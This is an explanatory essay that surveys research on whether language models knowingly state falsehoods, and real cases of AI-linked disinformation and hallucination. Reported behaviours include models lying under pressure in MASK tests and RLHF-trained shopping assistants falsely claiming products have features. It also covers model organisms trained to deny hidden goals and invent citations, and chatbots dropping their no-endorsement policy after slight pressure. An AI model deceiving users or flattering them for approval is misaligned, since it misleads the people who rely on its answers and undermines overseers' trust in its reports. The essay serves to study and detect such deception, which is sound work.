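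They count all of these as deception, which they define as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, and place them on a scale from hallucination at the low end, where misleading output is a side effect of training, to strategic deception at the high end. To classify an output as strategic deception, an investigator needs evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected the output for that reason. An output's place on the scale depends on the "best-supported explanation" of why it misleads, not on the output itself. An output can also have several causes at once.

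Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, draw a firmer line by excluding ordinary hallucinations from deception. Their definition comes from research on animal signals, such as the false alarm calls that Fallis discusses. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits or could benefit the signaller. The definition is functional, meaning that it concerns the signal's effects rather than anyone's intent. But it still requires the signaller to have a belief, so applying it to a model raises the question of what the model represents as true.

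They treat a hallucination as deception if it meets three criteria:

- **Utility:** the falsehood becomes more likely the more it benefits the system.
- **Persistence:** it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time.
- **Causal impact:** it changes what the receiver believes and does in a way that produces the benefit, as a controlled experiment could show.

An invented citation that impresses one user fails this test, because the benefit is a coincidence. A model could pass if it invented more citations when users rewarded them, and kept doing so.

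The two accounts can classify the same behaviour differently. A model that has learned to flatter users because they rate flattery highly could meet all three criteria. Shi and colleagues would put most such flattery near the low end of their scale, because it needs no reasoning about what the user believes. However, both accounts recommend changing the incentive to see whether the falsehood changes with it.

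### What makes a falsehood "knowing"

Strategic deception requires evidence about objectives and reasons. A knowing falsehood requires evidence only about belief. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define it as a response that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false, given the conversation so far. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

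- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a document that states the fact.
- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove a pressure or incentive and change as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in its training without taking the statement to be true.

The ordered error about the Harrow Bay ferry qualifies on the first kind of evidence, because the prompt contained the right number.

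Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. Suppose the ferry's records list 9,000 passengers, but it actually carried 19,000. A model that reads the records and writes "19,000" has still contradicted what it took to be the fact. Fact-checking therefore can neither establish nor rule out that a falsehood was knowing.

### Asking neutrally and then under pressure

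Researchers can look for knowing falsehoods by asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 examples. Each uses a statement whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to make a false claim, for example in a press statement, and others ask about the fact neutrally.

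The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no statements, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, they count the answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. The table applies this rule to invented answers about the poverty rate.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | A lie? | Is the belief accurate? |
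|---|---|---|---|
| Always "above 5%" | "Above 5%" | No | Yes |
| Always "above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | Yes | Yes |
| Always "not above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | No | No |
| Always "not above 5%" | "Above 5%" | Yes, although it is true | No |
| Inconsistent | "Not above 5%" | No | No belief to assess |

A consistent mistake is honest but inaccurate. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai, so it would count as having no belief about the date, and its answers could not be lies.

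Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. A model without a consistent belief cannot lie by this measure, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, so comparisons between large and small models need some care.

Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intention that the receiver believe the statement. They assumed this intention instead of testing for it, and wrote scenarios in which someone could plausibly use the answer to deceive people. According to a summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six kinds of scenario tests whether a model will write misinformation when asked, and another has it continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In such cases the comparison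 may show that the model represented its text as false, but whoever made the request is the one who wishes to mislead.

To check their labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its answers had been truthful, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, though a later reply is weak evidence about an earlier state.

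Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". If the user replays the game with every earlier word unchanged, the model may answer "3". The model's state before the final question was the same both times, so it had not already chosen either number. A model's later account of why it gave a false answer could likewise be made up when the user asks for it.

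### Asking more than once

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that strongly favours the truth can therefore sometimes produce a falsehood. If it has a 90% chance of answering truthfully each time, the probability of at least one false answer in ten independent attempts is:

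1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for mistaking such an answer for the one the model preferred. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and conceal the trade. Nothing in the program connects the concealment to the trade, though the result looks deceitful. Investigators can avoid the mistake by examining the model's probabilities or, if they cannot see them, by asking the same question many times.

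Even a consistent preference for a false answer may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov suggests comparing false denials of an illegal trade, which let the model keep its gains, with false admissions, which gain it nothing. If the model favours only the false denials, the advantage probably contributes to that preference. If it makes both errors equally often, it may just be bad at reporting what it did.

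The table shows how an investigator might interpret two sets of ten invented answers to one factual question.

| Neutral question | Question with an incentive to lie | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different wrong answers | Ten different wrong answers | Guessing |
| The same wrong answer ten times | The same wrong answer ten times | A stable mistake |
| Right ten times | Right nine times and wrong once | Chance in the choice of words |
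| Right ten times | Wrong ten times, always in the direction that pays | A knowing falsehood, unless the incentive changed the model's belief or it was playing a part |

To tell a stable mistake from a knowing falsehood, the investigator needs answers to the neutral question as well as repeated answers to the incentive question, because both a mistake and a falsehood can produce the same wrong answer ten times.

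### Whether claims follow confidence

A model can also make claims without much regard for its own estimate of whether they are true, which is close to what philosophers call bullshit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this with a Bullshit Index. For each of many statements, they record the model's belief *p*, which is the probability it gives to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question. They also record its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it asserts that the statement is true and 0 if it asserts that it is false. The index is:

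BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim:

*r* = [(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*] × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

In this formula, *μ*₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The index depends on which ones it asserts.

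| Statements it claims are true | Correlation | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with beliefs 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| Those with beliefs 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Systematically lying |
| Those with beliefs 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |

A liar and a sincere speaker get the same low index because the claims of both depend on what they believe. Only the sign of the correlation between belief and claim distinguishes them. The index does distinguish two kinds of hallucination. It stays low when the model makes an honest mistake, asserting something false that it believes, and rises when the model's false claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

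Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. They used small Llama models as shopping assistants and trained them for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant could see a product's features, while the shopper could see only its price. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8B, claimed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted.

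| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A claim that the product had the feature fits Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of a knowing falsehood if the information showed that the feature was missing and the model read that information correctly. If the information did not mention the feature, the claim was a guess that could have been true.

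The index rose by 0.285 after this training. The training weakened the correlation between the models' claims and their estimates of what was true far more than it worsened the estimates themselves, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the new false claims. The correlation weakened rather than reversed, so the index indicates greater indifference to the truth, not systematic lying.

Errors rewarded in this way resemble Fallis's adaptive disinformation. But the researchers set up the incentive deliberately in two small models, so the result does not show how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

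The index needs many statements, so it describes a model's overall behavior and cannot classify a single sentence. It cannot be calculated if the model claims that everything is true, because there are then no statements it claims are false to use for comparison. It also misses true statements that mislead, such as one that mentions an investment fund's strong returns but not its high risks. Such statements became more common after the training, and the harm they did to shoppers' choices nearly doubled.

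### Ordered lies inside the model

Researchers with a copy of a model can record its internal activity or switch parts of it off. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, compared a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when it answered factual questions normally and when the prompt told it to lie. They define the two rates as:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth given an intention to lie)

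P(truth) is the total probability that the model gives to all correct answers. The prompt supplies the "intention", such as "Tell a lie" or the role of a salesperson who must sell no matter what. If the model is right 95% of the time when asked plainly and 4% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 96%.

When the model was told to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate layers produced candidate answers such as Sydney and Melbourne while it processed the formatting markers between the question and the answer. Interfering with the processing at those markers often made the model tell the truth. The model did not use the markers in the same way when it answered truthfully.

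Huan and colleagues then searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and this model has 1,024. Disabling just 12 of them reduced the rate of ordered lying to about the hallucination rate. In a related example, the prompt asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, and the model described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads disabled, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

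This is good evidence that the lies the model told on instruction depended on components that ordinary correct answers did not need. Ignorance cannot explain the lies, since the right answers returned when the researchers disabled a few of these components. It is less clear whether the components are specific to lying. They might carry any instruction to give an unusual answer, in which case disabling them would make the model worse at following such instructions without making it more honest.

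A second problem is that the definition of lying counts every wrong answer that follows an order to lie. If the model does not know the answer, its wrong answer counts as a hallucination under a plain prompt and as a lie under the order, even if the order made no difference. Conversely, a model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia might obey the order by answering "Canberra", which would count as the truth. Huan and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the 12-head experiment by using questions that the model rarely got wrong unless told to lie. The formula would be much less reliable for obscure facts, which models are most likely to hallucinate about.

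They also found that the internal activity behind true answers was generally closer to that behind hallucinations than to that behind lies. This makes sense if hallucinating is a failed attempt to answer correctly. But the model produced its true answers and hallucinations under honest prompts and its lies under dishonest ones, so the prompts may account for some of the distance between lies and true answers.

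In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tries to separate lying from merely being wrong by comparing a model trained to lie with a "naive liar". The first, a small GPT-2 model, learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The naive liar learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of each model's internal activity lay outside its eight main patterns. This share was more than twice as high for the model that had also learned the truth, although both gave the same wrong answers. The naive liar is a useful control, but the comparison was imperfect because only the other model's prompts contained the trigger word.

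Nyoma also compared lies that models told in a role-play with real hallucinations. On Phi-3-mini, the measure separated the two completely. On the smallest model, hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers, so a high score could just mean the model was uncertain. The role-play prompts were also longer, and length raises the score. Nyoma controlled for length when comparing lies with honest answers on the smallest model, but not when comparing lies with hallucinations on Phi-3-mini.

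### Mistakes that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that some hallucinations come from associations a model has learned rather than from gaps in its knowledge, so an investigator who looks only for signs of guessing might miss them. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the text that models learn from. This association can help a model generate true statements about his life there, but it can also lead to the false statement that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. By contrast, a model with no information about a person named Brenda Johnston may complete "was born in the city of" with "Portland" for no reason connected with her.

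To separate these kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model writes its answer. They called an error an associated hallucination if this changed the answer's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced associated errors through much the same internal steps as correct answers.

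They then tried to separate each kind of error from correct answers, using both internal activity and simpler signals such as the probability of the answer. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for each kind of error in LLaMA-3-8B.

| | Number of errors | AUC for telling them from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 0.86–0.93 |

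Asking the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem, because consistency checks also struggle with associated hallucinations, which are mistakes that look the same on every attempt. These made up about 16% of all errors but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

These results make it less convincing to interpret the separation between truths, hallucinations and lies as Huan and colleagues do, as a sign that the model has some imperfect awareness of whether its answers are true. Cheang and colleagues argue that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and a model can recall a false association as easily as a fact. Hallucinations may look different from truths only because most of them don't draw on a learned association.

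The results do not undermine the idea that a model can knowingly state a falsehood. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago because the two are strongly associated may have no contrary belief, in which case a lie detector should not react. The practical danger is treating confident recall as a sign that the model knew the truth. Cheang and colleagues studied only short factual completions by two small open models, so the proportions could be quite different for long answers or newer systems.

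### The same denial from two models

Two models that gave the same answer provide the most direct evidence that internal activity can reveal what a text cannot. Hollinsworth and colleagues used "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had it and was lying, while the other was telling the truth.

The researchers removed the reasoning that the models had written before answering, so the transcripts had the same structure. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, then separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

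The probe had learned from other falsehoods, so it was not simply trained to recognise these two models. But the models differed in training as well as honesty, and some other effect of that training could have influenced the scores. Using the label "lie" also assumes that training gave one model a belief about its own goal.

That assumption is not always safe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

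They therefore trained 13 organisms that write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and then denies it. Another kind invents citations when answering questions about AI safety and denies doing so. Its citations would look like the one that misled the student researching sleep and memory, but they would be deliberate in the sense that the plan to invent them appears in the model's reasoning.

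Detectors that had worked well on lies told in response to a prompt did much worse on these organisms. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.5. For three detectors based on internal activity or answer probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the lies.

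Testing a lie detector is circular. Researchers need confirmed lies to test it on, and to confirm a lie they have to show that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already find. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues concluded that the detectors they tested could not support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' result, from October, suggests that better probes can do more, but better detectors will not remove the circularity.

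### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises three objections that affect most of these experiments.

One objection is that apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play gives its owner a false belief, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. The objection applies to Nyoma's triggered model, to the model organisms used by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues, and to the shopping assistants, which may have learned to praise products without representing what shoppers would believe.

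Another objection is that the model may be playing a part. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, as MASK requires for an answer to count as a lie, but it wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

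Role-play also makes GPT-4o's later admissions weaker evidence of deceit, because an actor would readily agree that the lines in a play were untrue. The admissions may still show that the model represented its statements as false, but not that it was trying to mislead anyone. The same applies to the lies that Huan and colleagues ordered and to the role-plays in Nyoma's study. Anyone who gives the order "Tell a lie" expects a false answer, so the answer need not deceive them.

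The remaining objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, but telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may have been an honest statement of a false belief. This is a serious problem for any test that establishes a belief under one prompt and assumes the model still holds it under another. MASK relies on this assumption, as does the second kind of evidence that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept for a knowing falsehood.

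Looking for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception avoids having to prove a motive, but the three objections still apply. A model can produce a false statement by reflex, as part of a story, or because the prompt has changed its belief.

Experiments can reduce the uncertainty by changing one feature of the situation at a time, such as what the recipient of a model's answer already knows. Shkolnikov tried this on two families of open models and found evidence that the recipient's knowledge can affect whether a model prefers a misleading answer, an effect that a reflex ignoring the recipient would not produce.

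Even so, the result would not show that the aim to mislead began with the model, which may have learned the strategy in training or taken it from the prompt. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out someone else's misleading script.

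## How intent was established in real cases

When a person uses a model to mislead others, the best evidence of intent is usually what they asked for, whose name they used, and what they did after someone questioned the text. Chatbot companies have some of this evidence in their account records, and courts can get more by ordering people to explain themselves.

### Two influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and the Iranian ones wrote about the conflict between the US and Iran. Neither campaign focused on the US midterm elections, which were less than a month away when OpenAI announced the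 bans.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. They hired people in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents meant to look leaked and to write scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

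The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. One, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), Instagram's information showed that his account was based in Iran, and X's showed that he connected through a "West Asia android app".

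Some of this evidence is weak by itself. The Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, but OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so anyone there would need one to use ChatGPT for any purpose. A request for a fake leaked document could come from a novelist. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when the fake documents circulate as genuine and the people behind them also run a research centre under an invented name.

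The operators' reports to their superiors were probably the best evidence of purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian accounts used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign content with its models. Someone with only the published texts would not have had this evidence. OpenAI had found similar material earlier in the year. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT to polish work reports mentioning their security precautions.

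Such reports are less reliable about what the operators achieved. An operator trying to impress a superior has a reason to lie about results but little reason to invent the aim. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says that in some reports the operators exaggerated successes or took credit for events they had no part in. Other claims are hard to check. The operators said they were behind an invented story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. The story had earlier been linked to a Russian network called Politology, but OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation ran both operations, so the claim may be true.

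The evidence also shows more about who was speaking than about whether each statement was false. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors". An operation can meet that definition without any false content beyond the disguise.

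In the August case, Russian operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality from social media comments, which is very direct evidence of concealment. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including real scholarship under the wrong names. One was a migration study attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The study itself may have been accurate, but the false byline was meant to make the institute look respectable so that readers would trust its other material, such as an index that praised Russia.

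### Wrong voting information

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions about the midterms. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, explains that the researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of all these answers, or about four in ten of the wrong ones, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

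Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a rate of nearly a third across chatbots, but that also counts incomplete answers.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A campaigner who sent the same dates to an opponent's supporters would be spreading a familiar kind of disinformation. The table compares the evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

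| Evidence | Russian and Iranian campaigns | Voting test |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompts asked for | Fake documents, pitches from invented journalists, reports to superiors | Answers to ordinary voters' questions |
| Who seemed to be speaking | Invented people and a front organisation | A chatbot under its own name |
| Coordination | Several accounts and identities working for one purpose | None reported |
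| Who stood to gain | The operators and whoever directed them | Nobody identified |
| Response to exposure | No public defence reported | Developers disputed the method or described improvements |

The voting study did not test for intent, so the case that the errors were accidental rests mostly on the absence of any sign of a purpose, but it is still fairly strong. Many of the answers were out of date, as one would expect from a model relying on old information. The errors also varied greatly between products, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic had a motive to mislead people in Michigan about the registration deadline.

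A more thorough investigation would check which side the errors helped. Gardner breaks them down by platform and language, not by party. The study's questions based on attacks were all about Democratic candidates, so they could not show whether chatbots treat attacks on the two parties differently.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides. One guide included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots often erred by citing inaccurate websites that also seemed to be AI-generated. An investigator would need evidence about the site's owner to find out whether such an error began as a lie, and the chatbot's answer provides none.

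What the developers knew is a separate matter. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, though the nonprofit said it had compared the web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If a developer confirmed that its chatbot was giving a wrong deadline and left it in place, Fallis's point about silence would apply, because the false belief would no longer be an accident. Disputing a test or trying to fix the product is different from knowingly leaving an error in place.

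A developer's policy is also poor evidence of what its chatbot will do. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports NPR's own test of five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after a little pressure, such as the user saying they were in a hurry. Since a chatbot's output can depart from its developer's rules this easily, one cannot infer from a slanted or false answer that the developer wanted it.

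### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have examined state of mind more closely, because the penalty for an invented citation can depend on it. The relevant standards form a rough scale from negligence (failing to take reasonable care) to recklessness (ignoring a serious and obvious risk) to bad faith (acting dishonestly or with another improper purpose). Some judges treat extreme recklessness as equivalent to bad faith.

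The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1 without checking them. On March 15 the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had generated for the decisions. They admitted the truth only after a further order in May.

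In that court's circuit, a judge who raises sanctions without a request from the other side generally has to find subjective bad faith, meaning fault in the lawyers' actual state of mind. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had seen strong signs that some of the cases did not exist and had consciously avoided finding out. He had also misstated how much he relied on ChatGPT, and LoDuca had given a false excuse about a holiday when asking for more time. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and said the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up soon after the airline's warning.

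The invented decisions were ordinary hallucinations when Schwartz received them. Between March and April, the lawyers gained new reasons to doubt them, although the wording stayed the same.

In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), from the same court, Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, wanted an early end to his court supervision. He got three nonexistent cases from Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a powerful search engine, and sent them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (no relation to the lawyer in *Mata*). Schwartz believed another lawyer had supplied them and cited them in a filing without checking them. Judge Jesse Furman thought Schwartz had been negligent, perhaps grossly so, but found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

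Other courts have applied different standards, so the same conduct can lead to different results.

| Case | Whose conduct | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Two lawyers and their firm | Subjective bad faith | Met, through conscious avoidance and misleading statements |
| *United States v. Cohen* (New York, 2024) | Cohen and his lawyer | Bad faith | Not met, though the lawyer was negligent |
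| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | The lawyer who used the AI tool and two who signed without checking | Whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked | Breached by all three, whatever they believed |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Three lawyers | Bad faith or its equivalent | Met by extreme recklessness |
| *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (London, 2025) | A solicitor who relied on his client's research | For contempt, knowing that the material was false or having no honest belief in it | Not met, but the court referred him to his regulator |

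A court can rule against a lawyer who didn't mean to mislead anyone. In *Wadsworth*, the court fined lawyers for failing to check the cases they cited, and honest belief was no defence. A database that labelled every such ruling "AI disinformation" would include many cases of carelessness.

Reckless cases are harder to classify. A lawyer who files a citation without caring whether it exists wants the judge to rely on it but may not want the judge to believe something false. This is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. It probably isn't disinformation on the usual definition, because the lawyer doesn't intend to mislead the judge about the case law. Conscious avoidance, as in *Mata*, is closer to disinformation, because the lawyer already suspects the truth and refuses to confirm it.

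These judges examined what people had known and done, without having to decide whether a chatbot had intentions. They relied on sworn statements, dates and the lawyers' replies to direct questions.

### Defamation by chatbot

Fault also matters in defamation law, but the defendant in the chatbot cases is the developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, even though Riehl had soon established that the claim was untrue and never published it.

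A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", which, despite its name, means publishing a statement knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. The court found no evidence of this and said he had not shown negligence either. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters had suffered no loss.

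The ruling distinguishes general foresight from knowledge. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but not that it would invent this accusation. Fallis faced the same problem with *The Onion*, whose editors know that some readers will believe its stories. OpenAI's warnings helped it in court, but under Fallis's 2009 definition they would count against it as evidence of foresight.

A complaint about a particular falsehood could change the result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had kept linking him to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, months after he told the company that this was false. If so, Meta could no longer say that it was unaware of the falsehood. They settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta's response to his complaint amounted to actual malice. A company can also know about a falsehood and try but fail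 to remove it, and its knowledge would then be weak evidence that the next repetition was deliberate.

### When a text passes from hand to hand

These cases show that a text's status can change when someone new uses or repeats it. In *Mata*, a hallucination was later used to deceive, while in the Russian campaign, disinformation was later repeated without intent to deceive.

According to Lautman, the operators in that campaign posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By the operators' own account, some schools held the events in good faith and sent back photographs. Stories then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America, and a Polish member of the European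 Parliament responded to one of them.

If the operators' account is accurate, a report that the schools held the events would have been true. The deception was about who had arranged them. A journalist could have confirmed the event, the school and the photographs and still misled readers by leaving out where the email came from.

A simpler invented case shows changes in both directions. The Harrow Bay ferry is running normally, but a program summarising its timetable writes that the service ends on June 1. The table traces that sentence through five parties.

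| Who has the sentence | What they know and do | On the European Commission's definitions | On Fallis's 2015 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summarising program | It makes a slip, and the clerk who asked for the summary sends it out in good faith | Misinformation | Not disinformation |
| The owner of a rival bus company | Knows that it is false and posts it to win passengers | Disinformation | Disinformation |
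| A visitor | Believes the post and shares it to help others | Misinformation | Arguably still disinformation, because the owner gave it the function of misleading |
| A chatbot | Finds the visitor's post and repeats it to a traveller | Neither fits well, since they concern the intentions of people who share content | Arguably still disinformation |
| A local newspaper | Quotes the sentence and says that it is wrong | Neither | Not disinformation in this use |

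The bus company's owner is still to blame for the lie, even though the visitor who repeated it made an honest mistake. The Commission's definitions and Fallis's account differ on what to call the visitor's post. The Commission's definitions suit someone deciding whether to blame the visitor. Fallis's account suits someone tracing a campaign, who would lose track of the story if it became misinformation again each time a sincere reader repeated it. Chatbots that repeat planted propaganda raise the same problem on a larger scale.

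An investigator therefore needs to know who wrote the text and when each person learned it was false. The clerk's original summary would be misleading evidence against the bus company's owner, because it shows that the falsehood began as an accident. The investigator should look instead at the owner's decision to post it. Evidence that the owner had checked the ferry's timetable first would establish that he knew the summary was false.

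### The NIST categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists hallucination and disinformation separately in its 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI. It prefers the term "confabulation" for hallucination, and defines it as false or erroneous content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. It covers disinformation under "information integrity", an entry about the wider exchange of information, including how generative AI makes large misinformation and disinformation campaigns easier to run.

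NIST separates confabulation, a fault in a system's output, from information integrity, which concerns the effects of false content once it circulates. This division doesn't quite match the one between accident and intent, because information integrity covers both disinformation and misinformation, NIST's term for unintentional false content, which it notes may come from confabulations. Claude's wrong Michigan deadlines belong under confabulation, and also under information integrity if voters pass them on. The Russian operators' fake leaked documents belong under information integrity, since ChatGPT was doing what they had asked.

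This overlap is sensible because an organisation that had to choose one entry might repair its model and ignore the people misusing it, or do the reverse. But neither entry includes a method for deciding whether a particular falsehood was deliberate.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the 2024 guide supplements. Applying the same change to the guide would remove the passage explaining how a system's accidental errors can become part of a wider problem when people spread them, but would not affect the definition of confabulation, which does not use the word "misinformation".
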